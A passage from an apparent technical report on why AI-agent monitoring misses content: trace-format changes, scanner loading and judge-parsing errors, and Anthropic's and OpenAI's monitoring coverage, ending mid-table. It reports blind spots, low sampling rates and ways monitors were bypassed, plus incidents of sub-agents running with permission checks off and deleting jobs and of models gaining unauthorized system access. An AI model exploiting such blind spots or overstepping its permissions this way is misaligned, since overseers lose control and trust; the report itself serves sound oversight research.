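With 100 calls that add 1,000 tokens each, the trace stores about 5 million tokens of input for a conversation of 100,000.

Google Cloud's *Instrument ADK applications with OpenTelemetry* has developers record messages in events, which are log entries linked to a span, rather than in the spans themselves. A monitor of these applications has to read the events as well as the spans to see the messages.

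OpenTelemetry also allows instrumentation to filter or shorten the messages it records. The token count may help reveal this, since a span with a count of 30,000 input tokens but only two paragraphs of text is incomplete. The comparison is rough because images and tool definitions also use tokens.

Vercel's AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, has the opposite default. According to Vercel's *Telemetry*, the SDK records inputs and outputs once a developer has set up tracing, and developers can turn this off to protect privacy, reduce data transfer or improve speed. So two applications can both use the standard names while only one records any conversation.

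### Typed parts

When a developer does opt in, each message has a role, such as user, assistant or tool, and a list of typed parts. In OpenTelemetry's example, a user asks about the weather in Paris. The question and the model's final answer are text parts, the model's request to the weather tool is a tool-call part, and the tool's reply ("rainy, 57°F") is a tool-response part. Code that collects only text parts would keep a sensible question and answer but lose the only evidence of where the answer came from.

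A trace stores system instructions in their own attribute if the provider accepts them separately from the chat, and in the chat history otherwise. A monitor that checks only the separate attribute would miss the airline's refund limit when the provider takes instructions as part of the chat.

The typed format is still clearly better than one long string of text, because a monitor can count the parts of each type and detect a type it can't handle. When a tool returns images, links and structured data, as the previous section described, the trace has to preserve the type of each part for these checks to work.

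### When the names change

Up to version 1.36, OpenTelemetry's conventions recorded each chat message as a separate event. Version 1.37 moved the chat history into attributes for input and output messages. To avoid breaking existing viewers, OpenTelemetry advises makers of older instrumentation to keep producing the old format by default and to offer the new one through a setting. Two services in one company can therefore both follow the conventions but store their conversations in different places. A monitor written for the new format would find spans from the service using the old format, but no messages.

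The conventions aren't final, either. The project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the new repository still had no official release by 21 August. According to *Moved*, OpenTelemetry's notice at the old address, that page is no longer maintained.

Adopting a standard can remove data that a monitor relies on, as happened with Google's ADK for the Go programming language. Version 0.4.0 stored the full model request and response under Google's own attribute names. Version 0.5.0 switched to the standard names but recorded only the operation, the model, the reason the model stopped and the token counts. A user, peterkarabinovic, reported the problem in issue 608, *GenerateContent spans missing opt-in support for capturing instructions, inputs, and outputs*. The user's team had written code to extract conversations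 from the spans and pass them to a monitoring system, but after the upgrade the spans no longer contained any conversations.

peterkarabinovic had no objection to leaving content out by default, which is what the standard recommends. The complaint was that the standard also recommends a way to opt in, and version 0.5.0 didn't have one. Spans kept arriving with believable token counts, so a team that only checked whether data was flowing would have noticed nothing.

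Google's *Releases* lists the new tracing and the removal of some old spans under version 0.5.0, with no warning that message content would disappear. Version 0.6.0 added structured logging, but none of its entries mentions issue 608. Google's general ADK documentation now describes a setting for logging prompts, but the tracing page, *Agent activity traces*, shows how to turn on message capture only for the Kotlin edition. These sources don't establish that conversations are back in the Go edition's spans, so a team using it would need to inspect some spans to find out.

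zxzinn (2025) pointed out in *OpenTelemetry Gen AI Semantic Conventions Support* that Vercel's AI SDK stored prompts, responses and tool definitions under names beginning with "ai." instead of the standard "gen_ai.". A monitor that looked only for the standard names would have missed all three. Vercel's recommended tracing integration now follows the standard, but the same package includes an integration Vercel calls legacy, which keeps the old names. A monitor needs to recognise those names to cover applications that still use it.

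| Software | Where it stores the messages sent to the model | Current position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry's conventions since version 1.37 | `gen_ai.input.messages` | Opt-in |
| Vercel's AI SDK, legacy integration | `ai.prompt.messages` | Vercel suggests moving to the standard names |
| Google's ADK for Go, version 0.4.0 | `gcp.vertex.agent.llm_request` | Gone from version 0.5.0 |
| tRPC-Agent-Go, an agent toolkit | `gen_ai.input.messages.otel` | Recommended for new readers |

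The last row is the most confusing. According to tRPC-Agent-Go's *Multimodal Telemetry Messages*, the toolkit also fills in the standard attribute with an older layout, which it keeps for existing users, and puts the layout that resembles the standard under the longer, non-standard name. A program that follows the conventions exactly would therefore find the standard attribute but might fail to parse its contents.

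Some trace readers allow for several naming schemes. Arize, which makes monitoring tools, has a package that looks for the standard names in Vercel's traces first and falls back to the old ones. Arize describes its support for version 5 and earlier of Vercel's AI SDK as "best effort", and warns that some of the standard mappings may be unavailable for version 5. Like a mail scanner that tries several parsers, the package works for the variants its developers have seen.

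### Steps and settings that the trace misses

Correct names don't help if the instrumentation didn't record the step. Google's Python library for its models can run tools automatically, sending each result back to the model until the model gives a final answer. DylanRussell reported in *Google GenAI instrumentation issues with automatic function calling* that the instrumentation wrapped only the developer's original call and wrote a single span for the whole exchange, leaving out the requests and responses in between. If the airline's agent had worked this way, the refund call would have been missing from the trace.

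Message content can be missing from a trace even when content capture is turned on. In *GenAI instrumentation not capturing content message*, julianocosta89 described a demonstration service whose spans contained no messages, even though it was configured to record them in both spans and events.

Vercel's documentation is unusually specific about what its traces leave out. The span for a tool call includes the result only if the call succeeded, so a monitor that reads only that attribute misses whatever a failed tool returned. Speech traces include text and the size of the audio, but never the audio itself. The SDK's experimental feature for making decisions, such as classifying or routing a request, records the questions and answers only if a developer enables a separate option. Even then, it records them under Vercel's own names because the standard has none for them.

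A developer can also bypass a monitor by accident. The AI SDK lets a company register a monitoring integration once for the whole application, but an integration attached to a particular call replaces the company-wide one for that call. If an engineer adds a debugging tool to the refund function, for example, that function's data goes to the debugging tool instead of the company's monitor. If an integration crashes, the SDK catches the error and the application keeps running. This is sensible, since customers shouldn't lose service because a logger broke, but it means the application can run unmonitored.

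### What Inspect Scout loads

Meridian Labs built Inspect Scout, the scanner library from the first section, with the UK AI Security Institute. Dubois and colleagues used Scout for the code examples in their seven-step method of log analysis. Scout can read transcripts from Inspect, Claude Code and several commercial trace viewers, including Arize Phoenix and LangSmith, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*. It can't restore messages that the instrumentation left out of those traces.

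The top of a scanner's code lists the messages and events it needs, and Scout loads only those. Meridian Labs treats reading the data a scan needs "and nothing more" as a design principle. Scout doesn't convert the other messages from their stored form, which can make large scans much faster. By default it processes up to 25 transcripts at once, so the memory saved on each one adds up.

Selective loading also makes gaps in coverage easier to find. When a network detector drops a packet or a schema drops a field, usually nobody has written down that it would. A Scout declaration puts the exclusion in a single line of code, where a reviewer can see, for example, that a scanner never reads tool results. A team with 50 scanners could list their declarations in an afternoon and find out whether any scanner covers a given type of message.

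The line that sets which messages a scanner loads still needs careful reading. One example in the documentation looks for swearing by the agent and loads only the assistant's messages, which is all it needs. Another example, in Meridian Labs' overview, searches the assistant's messages for words such as "password" that might indicate secrets. It would miss a password that a tool returned to the agent unless the agent repeated it. This may suit a user who is worried that the agent will reveal secrets in its replies, but the rest of the team might assume that a scanner named "secrets" checks more than that.

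In Scout, a scanner that declares "all" messages receives no events, because events have to be declared separately. Events record individual actions such as model calls and tool calls.

Content can also disappear after loading. A scanner may load every message, including the system message, and then use the standard routine to turn the transcript into text for an AI judge. As the first section described, that routine drops system messages by default and can drop reasoning and tool use. The declaration at the top of the scanner still covers all messages, so an auditor who checked only that line would wrongly conclude that the judge received the operator's rules. Custom loaders can also drop content. Meridian Labs gives an example that passes a scanner pairs of user and assistant messages to check for refusals, so the scanner never receives the tool messages between them.

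### When the scanner can't read its own judge

An AI judge replies in text, which code has to turn into a result. In a simple example from Meridian Labs, a scanner prompts a model to say whether an agent became confused, starting with "Yes" or "No" and then explaining. The code checks for a word at the start of the reply and records true if that word is "yes", in upper or lower case. It records false if the reply doesn't start with a word, perhaps because the judge opened with a formatting mark.

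Any other opening word has the same effect. If a judge ignored the instruction and wrote "The agent clearly becomes confused at message 12", the scanner would record false, even though the judge had found the problem and cited the message. In a table of results, this false would look the same as one from a judge that found nothing wrong.

The Meridian Labs code is a teaching example, and its result includes the judge's whole reply as an explanation and the opening word, if there was one, as the answer. A team can therefore list every result whose answer is neither "yes" nor "no" and read those replies, but someone has to think of doing so.

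The documentation also gives a shorter version in which the developer declares that the answer is boolean and leaves the rest to Scout. Other declared types include numbers, categories and structured JSON. One well-tested piece of code then handles the format for every scanner, so developers don't each write a slightly different search for "yes". But a boolean can only be true or false, and some replies can't be parsed as either. Whichever method they use, teams need to know what the code records for those replies.

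A Scout result can hold any type of value, so a custom scanner could record "unparsed" where the example records false, or it could raise an error. According to Meridian Labs, Scout by default catches and reports errors in individual scans, and the user can retry the failed scans or finish the job without them. Users can also set Scout to stop the whole job at the first error, which is useful during development. Errors are a nuisance, but they let the user see how many transcripts have no verdict.

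Validation will catch some of these parsing errors. Scout can compare a scanner's results with human labels, and a "yes" that the code failed to read would show up as a missed case. But the team might then rewrite the judge's prompt or pay for a better model when the fault is in one line of parsing code. After a repair, the developer should also raise the scanner's version number so that Scout scans old transcripts again.

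### Accuracy of 0% or 76%

In *When the Ruler is Broken*, Garware and Zisad (2026) measured how much a parser alone can change a result. They trained a version of TinyLlama, a very small language model (1.1 billion parameters), to sort security log entries by type of threat, such as data theft or an attack on a database, and to rate the severity of each. They used 450 labelled examples for training and 50 others for testing.

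Two parsers processed the same 50 outputs. The strict one followed the original evaluation and searched for exact field names, ignoring only capitalization. The expected name for the threat field had an underscore between its two words, but the model wrote a space. The strict parser therefore found no threat type in any of the 50 outputs, raised no error and scored every one as wrong.

| Measure on the same 50 outputs | Strict parser | Tolerant parser |
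|---|---|---|
| Correct threat type | 0% | 76% |
| Correct severity | 58% | 58% |

Severity is a useful comparison because its field name is a single word, which both parsers could find. The severity score stayed the same, so the model's output can't have changed between the two measurements. Claude Sonnet, with no special training on security logs, got 88% of the threat types right under the same tolerant scoring. With the strict parser, the small model would have appeared to be 88 points behind Sonnet when the gap was 12 points.

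The experiment shows that a parser can completely hide a working model. Because it covered only one small model, one task and one mismatched name, it can't show how often this happens or how large the loss usually is. The 76% is also imprecise, since 38 correct answers out of 50 give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 63% to 86% by the method the researchers use elsewhere in the paper.

Besides accepting different spellings of the field name, the tolerant parser mapped detailed labels onto 13 broad categories before scoring and cut off some repetitive output. Garware and Zisad attribute the whole 76-point gap to the mismatched name, but a parser that fixed only the name might have scored lower than the tolerant one. They acknowledge that they didn't measure how often the tolerant parser accepts a wrong answer as right.

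That omission weakens the paper's recommendation to treat published accuracy figures from parsers of this kind as lower bounds. The recommendation holds for a parser that only misses correct answers, but a loose parser can also count wrong answers as correct, which makes the published figure too high. The paper also doesn't explain why the original evaluation reported 68% when a strict parser meant to replicate it scored a retrained copy of the model at 0%. If the original model used the underscore and the retrained copy didn't, retraining alone was enough to break the measurement, which would worry anyone who updates the model behind a monitor.

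In monitoring, the same mistake makes results look better instead of worse. A score of 0% is alarming, so somebody investigates. But if a scanner records unreadable verdicts as false, its report shows no problems, which is what everyone hoped for, so people have less reason to check it. A partial failure would be even harder to notice. If a judge used the wrong format in one reply out of 20, the number of flags would fall by about 5%, assuming the format was unrelated to the verdict, and a change that small could easily pass for normal variation.

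Garware and Zisad propose that researchers inspect any category with accuracy below 50% and report separately how many failures were wrong answers, empty outputs and parsing errors. The three-way split would be useful for monitors too, but the threshold would not, because the one-in-20 failure would never trigger it. A monitor could instead report its number of unparsed verdicts every time, even when it is zero.

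### Long runs and sub-agents

A single research run by an AI agent can now generate millions of tokens, which is too much for one person to read or for many AI judges to take in at once. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris et al., 2026) describes a tool for following such runs, which the UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs built on Scout and released in October 2026. The tool places everything on one timeline, with a step for each output of the main agent. Ordinary code extracts recorded facts, such as token counts and messages from the human operator, while AI judges label what the agent was doing. A reviewer can trace each label back to the part of the transcript it came from.

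The researchers demonstrate it on one run in which an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 had to investigate a machine-learning question and write a paper. The agent made 554 tool calls, received 57 messages from its operator and handed tasks to separate agents, called sub-agents, 79 times. The run generated about 13 million tokens, 89% of them in the sub-agents' work.

It also included eight context compactions. When a conversation nears the model's context limit, compaction replaces older messages with something shorter so that the run can continue. The full history then differs from the model's context, and a monitor may need both. Suppose compaction removes the refund limit from the airline agent's context. A monitor with only the full history would report that the agent had ignored the limit, even though the agent no longer had it. A monitor that reads only the latest context would have no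 record of the limit.

Transect marks each compaction on the timeline, so reviewers can check whether the agent's behaviour changed afterwards. In this run, a new phase of work began within three steps of three of the eight compactions, and within ten steps of one more. Pilditch and colleagues report these counts but don't claim that compaction caused the changes, since the agent might have changed phase at those points anyway.

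Sub-agents are the larger problem. Transect's standard scanner labels each one according to the instructions the main agent gave it, "which may differ from what they actually did". A sub-agent told to check citations gets a citation label even if it spent its time on something else. This shortcut is reasonable for an overview of a research project, but it would be a serious gap in a safety monitor, because a sub-agent could do something harmful that its instructions don't mention.

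The judges that labelled research activities read the main agent's 580 outputs, each with up to three outputs on either side for context. They didn't individually label the sub-agents' outputs, which contained almost nine-tenths of the tokens. Only two of the 580 received the label for forming hypotheses. Pilditch and colleagues caution that the judge may have overlooked hypotheses that came up during other work, because each output could have only one main label. They call a missing label weak evidence that the behaviour was absent.

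To test the labels' stability, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7, the same model that had done the research, label every output five times. The five labels agreed for 474 of the 580 outputs, or 82%. The judge is therefore fairly consistent, but its labels could still be wrong, so the researchers recommend comparing them with labels from human experts, which this demonstration didn't have.

Scout's timeline scanners are another way to check the sub-agents' work. They arrange a run as a tree, with a branch for each agent, and scan each branch separately. A problem spread over several agents might still look harmless in each branch. According to Meridian Labs, the feature exists only in the development version so far.

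Pilditch and colleagues did follow part of the sub-agents' work by tracing the files they shared. A custom scanner matched each recorded read of a file to an earlier write by another session, and found 922 such connections among 131 sessions. There were more sessions than sub-agents because the sessions also included scheduled tasks and the agent's own chats, which a monitor would miss if it looked only for sub-agents. About two-thirds of the connections involved the folder that contained the manuscript.

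They then tried to work out the purpose of each connection. Fixed rules labeled 150 and AI judges labeled 214, leaving 558 (61%) unclear. The paper attributes the gaps to the scanner, which hadn't parsed some shell commands or the direct messages between agents, and to the agent's software, which hadn't recorded the content that agents read, the versions of files or what sub-agents sent back when they finished. Better parsing can recover the commands and messages from this run's transcript, but the software will have to log the rest in future runs.

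## Internal monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI rely on AI agents for much of their own coding and research, and run AI monitors over the records of that work. The monitors look for misaligned behaviour, such as an agent working around a restriction to finish its task. Both have published figures on how much traffic their monitors cover, but the figures are hard to compare because each company counts different traffic.

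Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August gives the more detailed account. The 186-page report assesses whether the company's models could contribute to a catastrophe, and covers events up to 15 July. An appendix describes offline monitoring, which examines records after the event, separately from controls that can stop an action before it happens. Monitoring coverage had been growing for some months. The February *Risk Report* (2026) described offline monitoring of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and in April Anthropic said it hoped to improve the coverage of its internal monitoring.

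### What Anthropic's monitors read

By August, two monitors were reading samples of Anthropic's internal traffic. Each is a version of Claude instructed to look for misbehaviour. One receives only completions, which are a model's responses to single calls. The other also receives the prompt, which is everything the model was responding to. Some completions include extended thinking, the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

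The first four columns below come from *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of that report by the cybersecurity blog ai.rud.is. The last column, calculated from the rates, gives the number of items of each kind needed for at least an even chance that the monitor reads one, assuming it samples at random.

| Traffic | Monitor | What the monitor receives | Share it reads | Items needed for an even chance |
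|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completions with extended thinking, from common agent scaffolds | Claude Opus 4.6 | Completion only | All | 1 |
| Completions with extended thinking and tool-use markers | Claude Opus 4.6 | Completion only | 5% | 14 |
| Impactful tool calls from common coding scaffolds | Claude Opus 4.8 | Prompt and completion | 25% | 3 |
| Other internal API traffic with tool-use markers | Claude Opus 4.8 | Prompt and completion | 0.2% | 347 |
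| All other traffic | Claude Opus 4.8 | Prompt and completion | 0.02%, inconsistently | 3,466 |

Software sorts the traffic, mostly by format, before either monitor reads any of it. The criteria are whether the traffic came from a common scaffold, whether the text has markers of tool use, and whether the model used extended thinking. Sorting this way is sensible because running a large model over everything is expensive, and a team can write reliable parsing code for a scaffold it knows.

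Format is only a rough guide to danger, though. Suppose a research team replaces a common coding scaffold with one it wrote itself. The agents do the same work with the same permissions, but the share of their impactful calls that the second monitor reads falls from 25% to 0.2%. If the new scaffold also writes its tool calls in a form that the sorting code doesn't recognise, the share falls to 0.02%. This can happen without anyone on either team making a decision about monitoring. The renamed trace fields in OpenTelemetry and Google's ADK caused a similar problem, and sorting rules need the same upkeep.

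The completion-only monitor reads the largest share of its traffic but has the least context. For example, it wouldn't receive the airline's refund limit, which is in the prompt, so it could spot the problem only if the agent mentioned the limit in its reasoning.

For the 25% row, tool calls have to be classified as impactful or not before the monitor reads them. This classification is already a judgement about risk, and an impactful call that is misclassified falls into a row with a much lower rate.

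The low rates are less bad for long runs than they appear in the table. One run can include hundreds of calls, and if each call is sampled separately at 0.2%, the monitor has about an 18% chance of reading at least one call in a run of 100. A call sampled late in the run would also show the monitor most of the run's history, since its prompt usually repeats the earlier conversation. This probably explains why, according to the published figures, about half of all tokens from agent scaffolds reach the prompt-and-completion monitor at some point, although it samples only a quarter of the impactful calls.

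A second stage then filters out false positives and passes about 50 runs a week to researchers, who read them by hand.

Part of Anthropic's case for the system is that, for harms the company could still reverse, a misaligned model would probably make several attempts, many of these would fall on monitored traffic, and the company would detect at least one and respond. A few attempts are enough at 25%, but at 0.2% the argument holds only with very long runs or hundreds of separate attempts, so its strength depends heavily on which row the attempts fall in.

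The blogger thezvi objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic already detects and tolerates some kinds of misbehaviour, so catching one serious attempt helps only if reviewers can tell it apart from those. If they couldn't, that would be a failure of judgement, which a higher sampling rate would not fix.

Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring doesn't reach all agentic use and that there are simple ways to disable it. According to ai.rud.is, the company left the specifics out of the public version to keep them out of search indexes and training data. Outsiders therefore can't tell how incomplete the table is.

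### Eleven months without biological classifiers

The August report also disclosed a gap in the monitoring of what Anthropic calls human feedback platforms, where contractors chat with its models and rate the answers. Anthropic runs classifiers, which are models that check conversations and block help with biological weapons. The first Claude models with this protection came out in May 2025, but the classifiers did not check any conversations on the feedback platforms until April 2026.

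About 50,000 people had this access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. The great majority could hold open-ended conversations instead of only rating fixed answers. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted them. Many of those vendors couldn't have screened out even the less capable attackers in Anthropic's threat models, whom the February report describes as individuals or small groups with limited resources. In a footnote cited by The Next Web, Anthropic says an attacker could probably have got hired at one of its vendors before April 2026.

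The cause was one setting, meant only for internal use, that turned off both the blocking and the logging of whatever the classifiers would have flagged. If it had turned off only the blocking, somebody might have noticed much sooner. Some of the contractors were red-teamers, whose job was to try to get harmful answers out of the models. Their attempts should have triggered the classifiers regularly, and a log full of unblocked biological-weapons requests would have been hard to ignore.

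After finding the problem, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent during the affected period and flag harmful biological content.

| Source of the transcripts flagged as high risk | Number |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, on the same infrastructure | 757 |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 |
| Everything else | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 |

Staff read all 62 conversations in the last group and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because the conversations were mostly short. According to ai.rud.is's summary, Anthropic reasoned that serious help with a biological weapon would take weeks of sustained interaction.

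The review is decent evidence, but the point about short conversations is weaker than it sounds. The average contractor had about 2,660 exchanges, and someone who wanted sustained help could have spread it over many short conversations. Elsewhere in the same report, Anthropic says it wants to keep customer data for 30 days because a weapons project may consist of requests that each look harmless and are worrying only in sequence. A review that judged each transcript separately could miss such a sequence. The first pass could also have missed an innocent-looking question that got a dangerous reply, because Sonnet 5 screened only what people wrote, not the models' replies.

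Anthropic also wrote that the discovery implied an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It corrected its February report, which had rated the risk from existing types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible" without considering the feedback platforms. Anthropic now thinks the risk at that time was low, one step higher.

This was a configuration fault, not a parsing fault, and the contractors' messages were presumably in a format that the classifiers could handle. As in the parsing cases, the content existed but never reached the check, and the record looked the same as if nobody had asked anything harmful. Any detection rate that Anthropic measured for the classifiers in those months could have been accurate and still left out 133 million exchanges.

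The closest comparison is Vercel's AI SDK, where attaching a debugging tool to a function can disconnect the company's monitor from that function. In both cases, a setting with a legitimate purpose also removes the evidence that it is on. Anthropic's setting was presumably harmless in the internal uses it was built for, and became a problem only when it applied to tens of thousands of people outside the company.

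In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip of a second failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, then one of the company's most capable models, which ran without the biological classifiers. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of finding out, but by then the contractors had been able to reach Mythos Preview for about two weeks.

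### The agents that deleted jobs

Another incident in the August report involved AI use that the table of monitored traffic does not cover at all. An Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The company neither logged this employee's AI use nor covered it with offline monitoring. Old instructions led the main agent to start sub-agents with their permission checks switched off, and nothing monitored the sub-agents. One of them deleted a large number of jobs (computing tasks running or waiting on the cluster).

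Anthropic found out about the deletion because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and deleted the others by mistake, but says it can't confirm this because there is no monitoring record. The uncertainty matters because deliberate sabotage would call for a quite different response than a mistake.

Raising the rates in the table would not have helped, because a monitor can only sample traffic that some system has logged. Even the "all other traffic" row must cover only traffic that the pipeline receives. A coverage percentage calculated from the pipeline's own counts would leave this employee's agents out of both the numerator and the denominator.

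The missing traffic was also unusually risky. An agent that summarises meeting notes and an agent that runs on a sensitive cluster with permission checks turned off might use the same number of tokens, so a percentage based on token volume would give them equal weight.

Blocking controls introduced since then would very likely have prevented the sub-agents from skipping the checks. These controls act on the agent directly, so they don't depend on a monitor reading the transcript later. But as of the August report, offline monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters.

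### Evaluations, and the expansion of 31 August

Two weeks after publishing the report, Anthropic announced that it had extended offline monitoring to most other forms of internal agentic use of its frontier models. It didn't give a percentage or list the forms that were still not covered. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Such controls might have helped in the case of the deleted jobs.

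Incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had prompted these changes. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards so that the evaluations could measure their capabilities. They had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left them connected.

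Anthropic admitted that its earlier work on containing and monitoring internal agents had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It had monitored some high-risk evaluations, a few of them in real time. For the rest, it had generally run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. According to ai.rud.is, the cyber incidents that led to the August report's higher misalignment rating all happened on traffic sampled at 0.2%. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give a sampling rate, so that figure is less certain than the rest of the account.

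Anthropic has since added a real-time classifier to its evaluation environments. If a model tries to escape the test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has also asked outside partners who test models with reduced cyber safeguards to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity. Network records would give the partners evidence of what a model did that doesn't depend on the transcript. Anthropic specifies that the monitor should be told which systems the model may touch during the exercise.

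Anthropic's search for past incidents also had a coverage gap. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Because of the volume and its wish to disclose quickly, the company relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a set of transcripts from evaluations that also had internet access. Staff found the set in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It included a fourth case of unauthorized access, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026.

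The scan never received the January transcript, so it could not have flagged it. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, had identified this weak point in a follow-up letter to Anthropic. The letter listed questions that the company had failed to answer fully. One was what period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 reviewed runs covered. Another was whether the company could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones, and it turned out that they were not.

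Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many. These included many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, training tasks, and the logs of sub-agents. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) to Claude for review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

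This is much stronger evidence than the first scan. Finding the known incidents again also shows that the first stage doesn't discard transcripts like those. But all four came from evaluations built by the same partner and involved the same sort of misconfiguration, so they are a narrow test of a filter that removed 98% of the material before Claude read it.

thezvi uses the episode against the August report as a whole. Anthropic's argument that its models aren't seriously misaligned depends on the company noticing if they were, yet it didn't notice these incidents until events at OpenAI prompted a retrospective review. thezvi overstates the case slightly by writing that the AI had unintended internet access 141,006 times, since Anthropic describes these as runs in which Claude *could* have obtained it. The objection doesn't depend on the number, though.

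More coverage also means more for people to review. Anthropic describes this problem in its training environments, where automated monitors look for tasks that a model can cheat on. By spring 2026, the monitors were flagging environments faster than staff could deal with them, and some reviewers dismissed correct flags as false positives. Flawed environments stayed in training even though the monitors had correctly flagged them. The offline monitoring of internal agents could have the same problem if its expansion gives people many more than 50 runs a week to read.

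### What OpenAI's 99.9% includes

In March 2026, OpenAI said that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. Its system looks far more complete than Anthropic's, whose table lists rates of 0.2% and 0.02%.

The two sets of figures measure different things. OpenAI's percentage is a share of coding traffic only, and Anthropic's lowest rates apply to completions from outside its common scaffolds. If Anthropic reported only completions with extended thinking from common agent scaffolds, it could say that it monitored all of them.

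*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes an exercise that provides some evidence about the rest of OpenAI's traffic. From 21 July to 11 August, an employee of METR and an employee of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined OpenAI's monitoring from inside the company. They could read its code, the monitor's prompts and internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. One of their two main aims was to estimate how much of the company's agentic AI use the system monitored.

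*Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports that 99.2% of internal traffic for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was eligible for monitoring. For agentic traffic through the Responses API, a general interface that software can use to call OpenAI's models, the estimate was between 75% and 94%. The API estimate excludes agents running on models weaker than GPT-5.5.

The Codex figure is close to OpenAI's own, and the small difference may not mean much, because OpenAI made its statement four months earlier and "coding traffic" may not be exactly the same as Codex traffic. But the share of calls that escapes monitoring is eight times larger at 0.8% than at 0.1%, which is 8,000 calls per million instead of 1,000.

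The API estimate matters more. How much it lowers the total depends on the share of OpenAI's internal agent use that goes through each route, which isn't public. The table below uses invented shares and assumes the two routes account for all of that use.

| Share of agentic traffic that goes through Codex | Overall share eligible for monitoring |
|---|---|
| 100% | 99.2% |
| 80% | 94.4% to 98.2% |
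| 50% | 87.1% to 96.6% |

If the split were even, between 3.4% and 12.9% of the traffic would be outside the system, which is 34 to 129 times the share a reader of the March statement might expect. The statement could have been entirely accurate when OpenAI made it, but a reader who took "coding traffic" to mean "what our agents do" would still have greatly underestimated the share outside the system.

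A monitor also doesn't necessarily read all eligible traffic. Under a loose enough definition, everything in Anthropic's table is eligible, including the last row, where the monitor reads about one item in 5,000. A percentage of eligible traffic is most useful when reported with the monitor's sampling rate and what the monitor receives for each item.

METR's range is wide, even though it came from two experienced people with access to the code and the staff. They could narrow the share only to between 75% and 95%, and Cross reports substantial uncertainty in both directions even then. An outsider with only a headline percentage has much less information.

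OpenAI was already expanding its monitoring system, but the exercise examined the system only as it stood on and before 21 July. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026), METR did not establish what the expanded system covers. The exercise also found vulnerabilities in the monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not checked this claim.

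In November, *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposed six claims for outside evaluators to test from inside an AI company. The first is that monitors cover every internal setting in which the company uses its models. The second is that the monitors would detect a rogue agent.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk assessment

METR reviewed Anthropic's August report under much tighter limits. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight. It is based solely on the internal version of the report, so it assesses Anthropic's description of its monitoring, not the monitoring itself. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any of it but made no redactions, and METR says its conclusions did not change during Anthropic's review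 of the text.

Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It said that its arguments probably still supported "very low", and that it changed the rating because of greater uncertainty. METR's best guess was that "low" was right, but for different reasons. It put most weight on the limits of what the models can do, and much less on safeguards or alignment training. METR also thought that Anthropic's report fell far short of what it would take to confidently rule out misalignment, and it wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal it if the risk were higher.

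If METR is right, the low rating depends less on monitoring than a reader of the August report might assume. An argument based on limited capabilities also gets weaker as models become more capable, so later reports will have to rely more on monitoring.

The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. Jurkovic and colleagues concluded from these examples that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic has a fair reason for withholding such details, since a public list of weaknesses could help somebody exploit them. But withholding them makes the public account too favourable, and readers can't correct for this.

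Anthropic also had an instance of Mythos 5, one of the models the report assesses, check the draft for omissions, giving it access to internal messages, documents and code. According to The Next Web, the model wrote that the draft was largely faithful but that one section was more reassuring than the full record supported. It also objected that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents about how its models behave. Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair and published them with the report, but kept the incident redacted.

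METR had tested Anthropic's monitors directly earlier in the year during a pilot assessment of four AI companies, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says that METR's researcher got past the monitors with modest effort, but that current models would find this very hard. Anthropic has patched some of the weaknesses found in that test. The report reviewed in October covers events only up to 15 July, so METR has not yet published an assessment of the monitoring that Anthropic added in August.

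## How complete coverage can be specified

Engineers closed most of these gaps one at a time, after somebody found them. A specification would state in advance what has to reach the monitor and in what form. These requirements depend on how content gets lost, so the table compares the main cases. *What We Have Here Is Failure to Validate* (Ali, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2021) reviewed ten security flaws from the summer of 2020, including the two new cases in the table, one in Apple's XML parsers and one in signed PDFs.

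| Case | Who parses first | Who acts on the content | Assumption | Visible at the time? | Remedy |
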